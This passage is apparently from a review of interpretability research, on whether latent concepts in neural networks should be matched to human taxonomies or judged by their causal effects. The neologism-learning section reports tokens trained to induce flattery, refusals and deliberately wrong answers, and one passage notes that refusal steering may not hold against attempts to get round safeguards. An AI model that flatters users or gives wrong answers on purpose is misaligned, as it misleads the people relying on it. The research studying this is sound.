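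For the labels they merged several existing image collections into one dataset, Broden. It has outlines of objects, parts and materials, whole-image labels for scenes and textures, and a colour name for every pixel. The counts by category are 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. These add up to 1,376, although the paper's illustration of the method mentions 1,197 labelling tasks. The scoring works as follows:

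1. Run every image through the network and record the responses of unit $k$.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of locations across the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge each response map to the size of its image and mark the region $M_k(x)$ where the response reaches the threshold.
4. Compare this with the region $L_c(x)$ labelled with concept $c$, and repeat for every concept.

The score is intersection over union, the area that lies in both regions divided by the area that lies in either:

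$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|} .$$

Suppose a unit's regions cover 10,000 pixels, lamps cover 30,000, and the two overlap on 4,000. The score is 4,000/36,000, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, and labeled it with the highest-scoring concept if several passed.

That threshold looks low partly because a unit is allowed to mark only 0.5% of locations. If a concept covers 5% of the area, the unit can score at most about 0.1, even if every pixel it marks is correct. Like F1, the score depends on both purity and coverage. Applied to words, it would give the bird cluster 19/401, or 0.047, just above the threshold. Changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

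Bau and colleagues tested whether units matched concepts only because Broden has over a thousand labels. They took a layer of 256 units from a network trained to recognise scenes and rotated it, replacing each unit with a mixture of all of them. This loses no information, because the next layer can be adjusted to undo the rotation and give exactly the same outputs. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, so the matches depended on how the trained network had arranged its units, not just on the number of labels. A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also concluded that units match concepts significantly more than one would expect of an arbitrary set of directions.

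Comparisons between networks also fit the argument from independence. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white images had almost no colour detectors. Networks trained to name scenes developed object detectors without being given object labels, and matched more distinct concepts than networks trained to name objects. Bau and colleagues suggest that recognising the objects in a scene helps a network recognise the scene.

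Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the automatic labels described the image patches that most activated each unit. Among units in the last convolutional layer that people had found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden's colours and textures described only a minority of those units well. They warned that a unit responding to a recognisable concept missing from Broden would score badly, so a low score can result from a gap in the label set.

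### Terms the reader already has

An explanation has to mean something to the person who receives it. If a bank turns down a loan and explains that cluster 417 was active, the applicant doesn't learn why. Bau and colleagues made this requirement part of their definition of interpretability, which they measured as agreement with concepts people can interpret.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description for people. They require that someone with suitable expertise be able to tell whether the concept is present in a text. They object to concepts taken from a trained model's activity because a direction in that activity can stand out statistically without corresponding to anything a person would recognise.

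The main alternative is to have a language model describe each latent concept in its own words. Feldhus and Kopf report that these descriptions vary with the prompt and the model used, and are often too broad. In an early test on 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, another model predicted each neuron's activity from its description, and only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1. A class in an established taxonomy usually has a definition and agreed examples, so readers are more likely to interpret its name the same way.

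Some evidence suggests that shared categories help people understand a model. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed people what activates a sparse autoencoder feature in a vision model, then asked them either to click where the feature would respond in a new image or to describe the feature. Features were easier to understand in models whose broad categories resembled people's, but agreement with people's finer judgements of visual similarity made no such difference. The comparison covered only six models. Colin and colleagues also criticise Network Dissection for equating interpretability with matching a label, since people may understand a feature that the label set has no word for.

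The need for familiar terms is a strong reason to translate latent concepts into human ones where a good translation exists. It is a weaker reason to reject concepts that lack a good translation, because people can learn new terms.

### A model trained on named concepts

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs went further and trained a model to use named concepts from the start. To build a library of concepts, they split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and had a language model tag each passage with its topics, purpose and style. This produced about 14 million different tags, which they grouped into 80,000 clusters using K-means. A language model rated the clusters for coherence and named all but the roughly 17,000 that failed. Merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts.

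Madsen and colleagues then placed the concepts in the Library of Congress Classification, the subject scheme of the US national library. The concepts occupy about 2,600 of its 6,517 classes, and 38% of them fall under science. Madsen and colleagues used the scheme to organise the concepts and sample from them, not to test whether they were correct.

Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Just before it predicts a word, it rewrites its internal vector $h$ as a sum:

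$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon .$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, $\hat u$ is a similar sum for 101,196 concepts without names, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The final step is linear, so one can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to the score of each possible word. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, had averages from 48.2% to 67.3%. The requirement to use named concepts therefore did not ruin the model's performance, though the stronger models scored much higher.

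Because a language model had named the concepts, there was a danger that it had given fluent names to groupings no person would recognise. Madsen and colleagues tested this in two rounds. For each of 100 concepts they listed words that are unusually common in passages with that concept, ranked by

$$\mathrm{lift}(w,c)=\frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w)} .$$

Nine people, usually three per concept, saw only these lists. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly it formed a recognisable concept. The mean rating was 3.52. Of the 303 responses, 55% were a 4 or 5 and 17% were a 1 or 2.

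In the second round, eight people rated how well several names fit the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where any name came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names that other participants had written in the first round averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 when chosen for their similar wording and 2.08 when taken from nearby in the Library of Congress scheme.

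So people tend to recognise the library's concepts, at least in this small sample. But 34 concepts are only about one in a thousand of the library, and many of the first-round lists were not clearly recognisable. The word lists also came from documents, so the study tested the names in the library and not what Steerling's internal variables represent. For the trained model, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well the words that each concept promotes fit its name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

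Steerling supports the argument from communication much better than the argument from independence. Its training rewarded it for using the library's concepts, so its agreement with the library can't be an independent check on them.

### Finding a concept on demand

Auditors usually start with a particular question, such as whether a hiring model uses an applicant's sex. With named concepts, they can go straight to the relevant one, while with a thousand unlabelled clusters they must read through them all and may miss it. Madsen and colleagues point out that people can monitor, strengthen or suppress a concept whose meaning was fixed in advance. Their library includes 38 labels for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to alignment.

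A fixed list also makes models comparable. Two training runs can produce different internal variables, but an auditor can check both for the same named concepts. Bau and colleagues likewise valued their score because it let them compare networks.

Coverage matters more in auditing than in the BERT studies. An auditor who used the bird cluster to detect bird names would miss nearly all of them. A model may also use the applicant's sex even if no single concept matches it, because that information may be spread over many features.

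Auditors can also search for a known concept by training a probing classifier on labelled examples, so they have good reason to keep human definitions and labelled data. But they do not have to judge every concept found without labels by the same definitions.

### Tested knowledge, and mistakes in it

Mature taxonomies contain a great deal of knowledge that specialists have used, disputed and revised, including facts that aren't obvious from appearance. Whales look a lot like sharks, for example, but zoologists learned from anatomy and behaviour that they breathe air and suckle their young. Classifying whales as mammals preserves that knowledge for people who have only seen photographs. If a latent concept matches a class in a taxonomy, each known fact about the class suggests something to check about the concept's members. This is part of the appeal of comparing protein features with Swiss-Prot.

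In *Abstraction Alignment* (2024), Boggust, Bang and colleagues compare a model's confusions with a human hierarchy. They assume that a model tends to confuse things it represents as similar, so a model that has learned the human category of fruit should confuse apples with other fruit more often than with motorcycles. Their method assigns the model's probability for each possible answer to that answer's node in the hierarchy. It then adds the probabilities upwards, so the value of "flower" is the total for poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower.

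The measure called abstraction match is the drop in uncertainty from a specific level of the hierarchy, $l_h$, to a more general one, $l_g$. It uses entropy, $H=-\sum v\log v$, which is zero when all the probability is on one node and grows as it spreads out. Averaged over a set of inputs $D$,

$$M(l_g,l_h)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\bigl[H_i(l_h)-H_i(l_g)\bigr].$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% to three answers for an image, giving an entropy of 1.37 bits. If all three answers are kinds of tree, the entropy at the next level is zero and the match is 1.37. If they belong to three unrelated groups, the entropy stays the same and the match is zero.

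Two further measures compare parts of the hierarchy. Subgraph preference is the share of inputs for which the highest value in one part exceeds the highest value in another:

$$P(s_a,s_b)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\max_{n\in s_a}v_{in}>\max_{n\in s_b}v_{in}\Bigr].$$

It can show, for instance, whether a language model prefers specific answers to general ones. Concept co-confusion measures how evenly a model divides its probability between two nodes, $m$ and $n$:

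$$C(m,n)=\frac{\sum_{i\in D}H(v_{im},v_{in})}{|D|\,H(0.5,0.5)} .$$

For a single input, values of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.97, while 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.47. One expert using the method on language models was surprised by high co-confusion between lawyers and painters, and another suspected the training text was responsible.

Boggust and colleagues applied the method to a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of pictures in 100 classes. When the pictures showed babies, boys, girls, men or women, moving up the hierarchy to "people" removed 74% of the model's uncertainty. For one picture, the model was divided between shark, whale and dolphin. If shark had 60% and the others 20% each, moving up a level would remove only 0.40 bits of uncertainty, because the hierarchy separates fish from aquatic mammals. A group for large ocean animals would remove all of it. The hierarchy is right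 about the biology, but the model had only seen pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so it was reasonable for it to learn a visual grouping.

In another case the hierarchy was at fault. Its category "vehicles 2" did not account for the model's confusions. CIFAR-100 has exactly five classes in each of its 20 groups, so its makers had to split the vehicles into two groups, which separated buses and trains from streetcars. Boggust and colleagues consider the split arbitrary. A researcher who never questioned the hierarchy would have blamed the model for the mismatch.

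They also examined a dataset of hospital records, comparing diagnostic codes assigned by people, not a model, with the ICD-9 hierarchy. Four coding experts were concerned at how often codes for "other" or "unspecified" conditions occurred together. The World Health Organization had already made the codes more specific in the next edition, ICD-10. A mature ontology is worth consulting because it has been corrected in this way, and CIFAR-100's groups had no comparable history. The strength of the argument from tested knowledge therefore depends on how well the particular taxonomy has been tested.

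Abstraction Alignment is a limited test of latent concepts. It infers a model's groupings from its outputs and provides little information when the model is confidently correct. Its three case studies involved seven experts in total and did not compare it with other methods.

### Readability and truth

One objection is that a concept can be easy to read and still be wrong. In the study by Colin and colleagues, people were most confident when describing features of the vision model DINOv2. Yet of the six models, DINOv2 had the features that people were worst at locating, and their descriptions of those features agreed least. A familiar name can produce the same false confidence. A match with a human taxonomy shows that people share the concept, but it supports the other two senses of "real" only with further premises.

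A match shows that the model uses the concept only if the model's outputs depend on the matched variable. Network Dissection cannot establish this dependence, since the rotated network gave the same outputs with far fewer matches. Steerling's design puts the named concepts on the path to the output, but how much they contribute still has to be measured. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts, including unnamed ones, account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to a prediction.

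One must also assume that the name covers everything relevant that the variable represents. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable named "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Even if changing the variable affected the output exactly as predicted, the explanation would mislead anyone who relied on the name.

When a model's concept matches a human class, we can conclude that the concept tracks a real division in the world only if we assume that the human class does. By Bayes' rule, the match is weak evidence if it would be common even without a real division, as when both groupings follow appearance. The concept must also include most of the human class and little outside it, because an arbitrary fragment of a real class need not be a real class itself. If these premises hold, it doesn't matter that a language model learned the category from people, just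 as whales are mammals whether someone learns this by dissection or from a book.

These premises all concern what follows when a concept matches a human taxonomy, and none implies that an unmatched concept is unreal. Madsen and colleagues gave Steerling three unnamed concepts for every named one, because they did not expect any fixed list to capture everything in the text.

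## The case that matching to human taxonomies biases discovery

Madsen and colleagues could leave room for unnamed concepts because they were designing a model. But critics argue that researchers who study a finished model and report only the concepts that match a taxonomy bias their results in advance, because they can find only what is on their list. If researchers check BERT only against 44 part-of-speech tags, they will describe it in terms of parts of speech, whatever else it has learned.

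The bias does more damage when researchers use the share of matches to compare methods. Suppose a model uses 200 groupings, of which 80 have a name in the taxonomy. Method A reports 100 groupings, of which 70 are named, 10 are unnamed and 20 are noise. Method B reports 150, of which 60 are named, 90 are unnamed and none are noise. B has found nearly twice as many of the model's groupings and made no mistakes, but only 40% of its output matches the taxonomy, against 70% for A. The score counts B's 90 unnamed groupings as failures, just like A's noise. Researchers who use this score to improve their methods will get better at finding groupings the taxonomy already names.

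Some benchmarks give a feature no credit unless it is relevant to a task chosen in advance. SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), includes one that measures how well an SAE picks out information for known tasks, such as detecting the sentiment or language of a text. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) uses SAEBench, but it also scores features by how well a generated description predicts their activity, which requires no list of tasks.

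### What predefined concepts hide in BERT

Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT's vectors to avoid this bias. They wrote that predefined concepts "reinforce the traditional linguistic knowledge" and give a narrow view of what a model knows. For example, the Penn Treebank has a single tag for cardinal numbers, while BERT separates percentages from sums of money. A researcher who looked only for the tag would correctly conclude that BERT represents numbers but would miss this distinction. A standard tag for people's names also covers groups that BERT separates, such as baseball players and soccer players.

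Dalvi and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of neurons that could identify a concept. They needed 74 neurons for the general category of person and only 19 for a finer one, Muslim names. This suggests that researchers can find more specialised parts of a model by using finer concepts. However, the two concepts came from different datasets, so the finer one may have been easier to identify.

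In these cases the taxonomy is too coarse, and linguists could fix that by adding finer classes. The argument is stronger if models have concepts that nobody would think to add.

### Three definitions of a feature

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered this possibility while studying how a network can represent more features than it has neurons. They first had to say what a feature is, and weighed three definitions:

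- **Any function of the input.** This is too broad. It would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat", although the first looks like a mixture of two features.
- **A property of the input that people can understand.** This fits all the examples they had described. But AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might find a chemical structure that helps its predictions and that people do not at first understand. The definition would exclude it.
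- **A property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.** Neurons that detect curves, for example, appear in one capable vision model after another.

They wrote the paper with the last definition in mind, but they admitted it is slightly circular and warned against settling on any definition too early.

The AlphaFold example is hypothetical, so it shows only that a definition based on human understanding could exclude a real feature. That is still a reason not to make understanding part of the definition. Defining features by what large networks do avoids the problem but is hard to apply. Researchers cannot train every larger network to check, and they still need a way to tell that a neuron is dedicated to one property. If they do this by looking for a theme in what activates the neuron, they are relying on human understanding again.

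### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs had done poorly in large evaluations, which led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to make them a lower priority, yet other researchers kept getting useful results from them. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, a version of the position paper introduced earlier, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) attribute this difference to whether the task takes a concept as input or produces one as output.

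The poor results come from tasks in which researchers name the concept first. These include the 113 classification tasks mentioned earlier and AxBench, an evaluation that used 500 concepts. In AxBench, four simpler methods, including just asking a language model, beat the SAE at detecting whether a text contained a concept. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better than increasing the relevant SAE feature for making a model mention something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

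The good results come from tasks in which researchers don't know what they will find. In one such task, the same five researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on vectors representing the headlines, selected the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe those features. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

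In another case, researchers at Anthropic used a close relative of the SAE to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active when the model finished the first line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. Experiments that changed the model's activity confirmed this.

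Peng and colleagues suggest why discovering concepts differs from detecting known ones. An SAE's features contain no more information than the vector they rebuild, and usually less, so a classifier trained on the original vector has an advantage when the concept is known. But that classifier can't produce a list of candidate concepts. A detector that misses many cases has failed, but mistakes matter less in discovery because researchers can check each candidate against the data afterwards.

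This is a good reason not to judge a discovery method only by how well it recovers known concepts. It doesn't fully explain the results, because the studies also differed in other ways and Peng and colleagues drew the distinction after seeing the results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who ran the 113 tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also looked at the single most useful SAE feature for each one. Some of these features had wrong automatic descriptions, and others seemed unrelated to the task. The team thought ordinary classifiers might have led to the same findings, although an SAE can separate several independent features where a classifier finds one broad one.

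"Unknown" here means only that nobody had specified the concept in advance. Rabbits, protests and economic inequality are all familiar ideas. Peng and colleagues identify concepts by descriptions in ordinary language, so their argument supports searching without a list, but it does not show that models have concepts people have no words for.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, make that stronger claim. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. A human taxonomy is a sample of human concepts, so matching can find only concepts that people and machines share. They point to a 2016 game of Go in which the program AlphaGo played a move that surprised top players, and to chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero.

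Matching can mislead researchers about the concepts that pass as well as those that fail. Hewitt and his co-authors expect even concepts that humans and models seem to share to differ on closer inspection. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume that it behaves like the human concept in cases they haven't checked. Hewitt and his co-authors would call it $\text{sentiment}_M$, as a reminder that it probably differs in ways still to be discovered.

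They propose coining new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts. Chess players talk about forks and pins because describing each position from scratch would take too long. A useful word is general enough to apply in many situations, specific enough to tell the listener something, and able to combine with other words.

Hewitt and his co-authors answer several objections. One is that larger models will converge on human concepts. They reply that systems with superhuman abilities will know things people don't, so the gap between model and human concepts should grow. Another is that a complete map of a model's internal mechanisms would make new words unnecessary. They reply that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the small worm *C. elegans*, but the map has not been enough to understand it.

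A harder objection is that existing words are enough, because a long enough description can express any concept. Hewitt and his co-authors accept that this may be true but say long descriptions are cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for new words, but it gives up much of the claim in their title, because if long descriptions are possible, people can understand machine concepts in their existing vocabulary, only less conveniently.

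### Teaching a model a new word

The position paper also sketched a way to create such words, which Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed and tested. It works like this:

1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary and start it with the vector of an existing word unrelated to the concept.
2. Collect questions that end by asking for an answer of the kind the token names. Pair each with a response that shows the concept and an ordinary response that doesn't.
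3. Freeze the rest of the model and train only the token's vector, so that the token makes the desired responses more likely.
4. Ask the model what the token means. It can list synonyms or answer a questionnaire, and another model condenses the questionnaire answers into one instruction.
5. Put the synonym or instruction in the token's place and measure whether the model behaves as it did with the token.

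For the third step, let $r(y)$ be the logarithm of how many times more likely response $y$ is than it was before training. With a desired response $y_c$ and an ordinary response $y_r$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[r(y_c)-r(y_r)]\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,r(y_c)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The first term rewards favouring the desired response over the ordinary one. The second rewards making the desired response more likely in its own right.

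The last step, called plug-in evaluation, is needed because the model may make up a meaning. The score is the share of the gap closed between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{normal behaviour}}{\text{training examples}-\text{normal behaviour}} .$$

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a token on single-sentence answers in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the token, it offered "lack", which looked like a mistake but did shorten its answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. The word also shortened the answers of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

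They then tested seven concepts with 2,100 training examples each. The table gives the percentage of the gap closed, and the last column shows the tested synonym that worked best.

| Trained behaviour | Token | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
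| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The long descriptions thus reproduced most of the tokens' effect, while the first synonym offered closed only 25% of the gap on average. But a description can score highly without meaning the same thing as the token. The examples of wrong answers were supposed to be factually wrong or otherwise flawed, but the description told Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters, among other things. It still closed 127% of the gap because the score measured only how wrong the answers were. A useful synonym also doesn't make the model's explanation true. In the reply that suggested "lack", Gemma also described the token as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without".

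A bigger limitation is that people chose these seven concepts and used English instructions to generate the examples. The experiment shows that a model can often describe a concept that people taught it, but not that it can discover a concept that people lack.

Where a plain English instruction exists, it may work as well as a new token. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two tokens in a different model, Mistral 7B. Their token for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for the written instruction. Their token for answers suited to children closed 69.2%, compared with 85.7% for the instruction. Using both tokens together reduced the figures to 84.5% for short answers and 23.4% for answers suited to children. This is a problem if the advantage of words is that they combine.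 Hewitt and colleagues got better combinations by training with more varied prompts.

Two experiments came closer to a machine concept. In the position paper, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had a Gemma model score its own responses out of 5, then trained a token on the ones it scored highest. Its responses averaged 3.8 when it was asked for extremely good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it was asked for the opposite. The later paper trained a token called "likely" on responses to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference response. Gemma met this standard 67% of the time with the token, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt. People defined both standards, but didn't know in advance which responses would meet them. These results show that a token can capture such a concept, but not yet that people can learn it from the model's description.

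In the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt acknowledges that nobody knows when models can give such descriptions, and asks whether models do worse when a concept depends less on particular words. Later work has also used trained tokens for other purposes, such as restricting access to unwanted behaviour that people have already identified (Africa and Holmes, 2026, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*).

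### Human categories return with the labels

Dalvi and colleagues formed clusters without a fixed list of concepts, but they used human categories to label them. They define a concept as a meaningful group of words, and they told annotators that a group is meaningful if its words are similar in meaning, grammar or form. They call a cluster "uninterpretable" if no person can identify what relates its words. They also wrote that BERT may well learn relations that people can't comprehend, but by their definition, a cluster based on such a relation would not count as a discovered concept.

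Other work also ties discovery to human concepts. Peng and colleagues require concepts to be described in ordinary language, and the ConceptX tool from Alam and colleagues reintroduces the kind of list of human concepts that clustering was meant to avoid.

Defenders of open-ended discovery can reply that labelling a cluster afterwards is much less restrictive than matching it to a list. Dalvi's annotators started with no labels and wrote their own, including one for *Game of Thrones*, which would not appear in any set of grammatical tags. Discovery is then limited to concepts people can recognise, rather than those linguists had already classified. In later rounds the annotators saw the labels already in use, which saved time but may have steered them towards familiar categories.

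Researchers also don't have to discard a cluster they fail to label. They can keep it as a candidate and return to it later, since a relation that three annotators miss may be obvious to a chemist or a baseball fan. This answers the objection only if researchers do keep such clusters and have another way to test them.

### Finding patterns that aren't there

People tend to find a theme in almost any set of words. Matching to a taxonomy fixed in advance guards against this habit, but open-ended labelling does not. For example, "anchor", "violin", "saddle" and "candle" were chosen without a theme in mind, but they could pass for a list of old-fashioned objects. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) studied how people interpret lists of words that a statistical model had grouped into topics, and found that people relied on what came easily to mind and what seemed typical of a theme, not on the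 words' probabilities.

Agreement between annotators offers some protection. Dalvi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.61 for whether a cluster was meaningful, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the score compares each annotator with a final answer that the annotators' own judgements helped determine, so it probably overstates how well they agreed independently. People can also agree on an accidental theme. Mixing groups of random words in with the clusters would show how often that happens.

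A convincing description can also fit a pattern that the model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model describe each feature, then measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the random copies scored close to the trained models. Scores were near chance in a control test that kept the trained model but replaced the input vector for each occurrence of a word with a new random one.

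The descriptions of the random copies' features matched real patterns. Those features tended to respond to one word or a few, a pattern that comes from the text and survives in an untrained network. In trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single words. Good descriptions therefore show that a feature follows some pattern in its inputs, but not that the model learned anything interesting. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained models with randomised ones.

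Researchers can test for a pattern without naming it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) gave a language model five passages, four of which activated the same feature, and asked it to pick out the fifth. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied a similar test to a model that predicts protein structures. Accuracy was above chance at the 5% significance level for 61 of 141 features, compared with about 7 expected by luck. The study set a stricter standard of at least 50% accuracy.

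An intruder test partly answers the objection, because it needs no label and guards against accidental themes. But a feature that responds to a single word would still pass easily, even in an untrained network. And a grouping that the model uses, but that neither people nor another language model can recognise, would score no better than noise. To find it, researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on recognising a theme, such as a change in the model's output when they change the activity behind the grouping.

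## The case for judging concepts by what they cause and predict

Researchers can learn something about a grouping without naming it if changing the activity behind it also changes the model's output. Some philosophers and interpretability researchers think such tests should decide which concepts to keep. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it mirrors a single true structure. By this standard, whether a concept matches a human taxonomy such as WordNet does not decide whether to keep it, because a match does not show how much the concept affects the model.

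Testing what a concept causes is the closest counterpart in interpretability to cladistics. Cladists classify organisms by ancestry rather than resemblance, and researchers who apply a causal test ask what the model does with a cluster's vectors, regardless of how close together they are. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. The comparison with cladistics is loose, though, because a lineage has one history, while a concept can matter for one task and not for another.

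### Removing, adding and swapping

Researchers can remove a concept, for example by setting an SAE feature to zero, and see what the model then gets wrong. They can add it by increasing the feature on a text where it was inactive, which they call steering. They can also swap it by replacing the activity from one input with the activity from another. Swapping is the most demanding test if researchers predict the new output beforehand, because when they remove a concept they usually predict only that something will change.

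*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm by swapping internal values between inputs. The researcher writes down the algorithm and guesses where the network stores each of its variables, then replaces the values there with those from a different input. If every swap in the network has the same effect as the corresponding swap in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that preserves what causes what.

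Their example is a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $S=x+y$, stores this at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. The test goes like this:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). The output is 6, and $S$ should be 3.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6), where $S$ should be 9, and record the activity at $L$.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activity at $L$ with the recorded activity.
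4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 rules out several alternatives. If the network didn't use $L$, the output would still be 6. If $L$ held $x$ alone, it would be 9, and if $L$ held the total, it would be 15. But the output would also be 12 if $L$ held $x+z$, so one swap isn't enough. Using (4, 5, 9) as the second input distinguishes the two hypotheses, since the output would still be 12 under the original hypothesis but 15 if $L$ held $x+z$.

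Researchers therefore run many swaps. Let $C_{S\leftarrow a'}(a)$ be the algorithm's output for input $a$ when $S$ takes its value from input $a'$, and let $N_{L\leftarrow a'}(a)$ be the network's output after the corresponding swap. Over a set $P$ of input pairs, the interchange intervention accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(a,a')\in P}\mathbf{1}\bigl[N_{L\leftarrow a'}(a)=C_{S\leftarrow a'}(a)\bigr].$$

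*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a score of 100% means the algorithm describes the network exactly, and a lower score means the description is only approximate.

Swaps can distinguish networks that give the same outputs. A network that added $y$ and $z$ first would give the same answer to every sum but a different answer to some swaps. For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a faithful explanation must match a model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Swaps also test whether the network uses a value, whereas probing might find $z$ at $L$ even if the network didn't use it there.

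Geiger and colleagues then tested two language models on the logical task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words such as "every", "no" and "not". A BERT-based model got 88% right, and an older type of network got 46%. Swaps showed that the BERT-based model partly followed the tree of logical relations behind the correct answers, while the other network did not. A human theory had passed a causal test, which is much better evidence that the model uses the theory's categories than a match would be. But unlike removing a cluster or a feature, swapping has to start from the researcher's hypothesis, as probing does, so it can't find a concept that nobody has thought of.

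### How much an intervention shows

Suppose that adding a certain direction to a chatbot's activity makes it refuse more requests. According to Joshi and colleagues, this shows that the intervention changes refusals on the prompts tested, so the researcher has a way to control the behaviour. It doesn't show that the direction is the only way the model produces refusals, or that it will still work on new attempts to get round the model's safeguards. It also doesn't show that the model has a variable for refusal, because the direction may mix several concepts.

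A negative result is ambiguous too. A network may have several routes to the same output, so removing one can change nothing even if the model normally uses it. Researchers can learn more by testing both whether restoring a component brings a behaviour back and whether disrupting it makes the behaviour disappear.

Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Typically, a paper identifies one circuit that can produce a behaviour and calls it "the" circuit. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings.

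### Tying a cluster to a single prediction

Most of the clusters in the BERT studies describe a layer as a whole, and nothing connects them to any particular output. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues set out to make that connection. Their method, LACOAT, has four stages:

1. Cluster the vectors from the training text, as in the BERT study.
2. For a new sentence, estimate how much each word contributed to the model's prediction, and keep the top words that together account for half of the total.
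3. Use a simple classifier to assign each of those words to one of the clusters.
4. Ask a language model what the sentence has in common with the cluster, without telling it the prediction.

For whole-sentence tasks, the clusters can also contain a vector that summarises the sentence. In one example, a model wrongly judged a negative film review to be positive. The review's cluster contained sentences with mixed opinions, a sign to the reader that the prediction might be wrong. Annotators looked at 50 explanations and said the cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases, while the language model's commentary helped in only 17.

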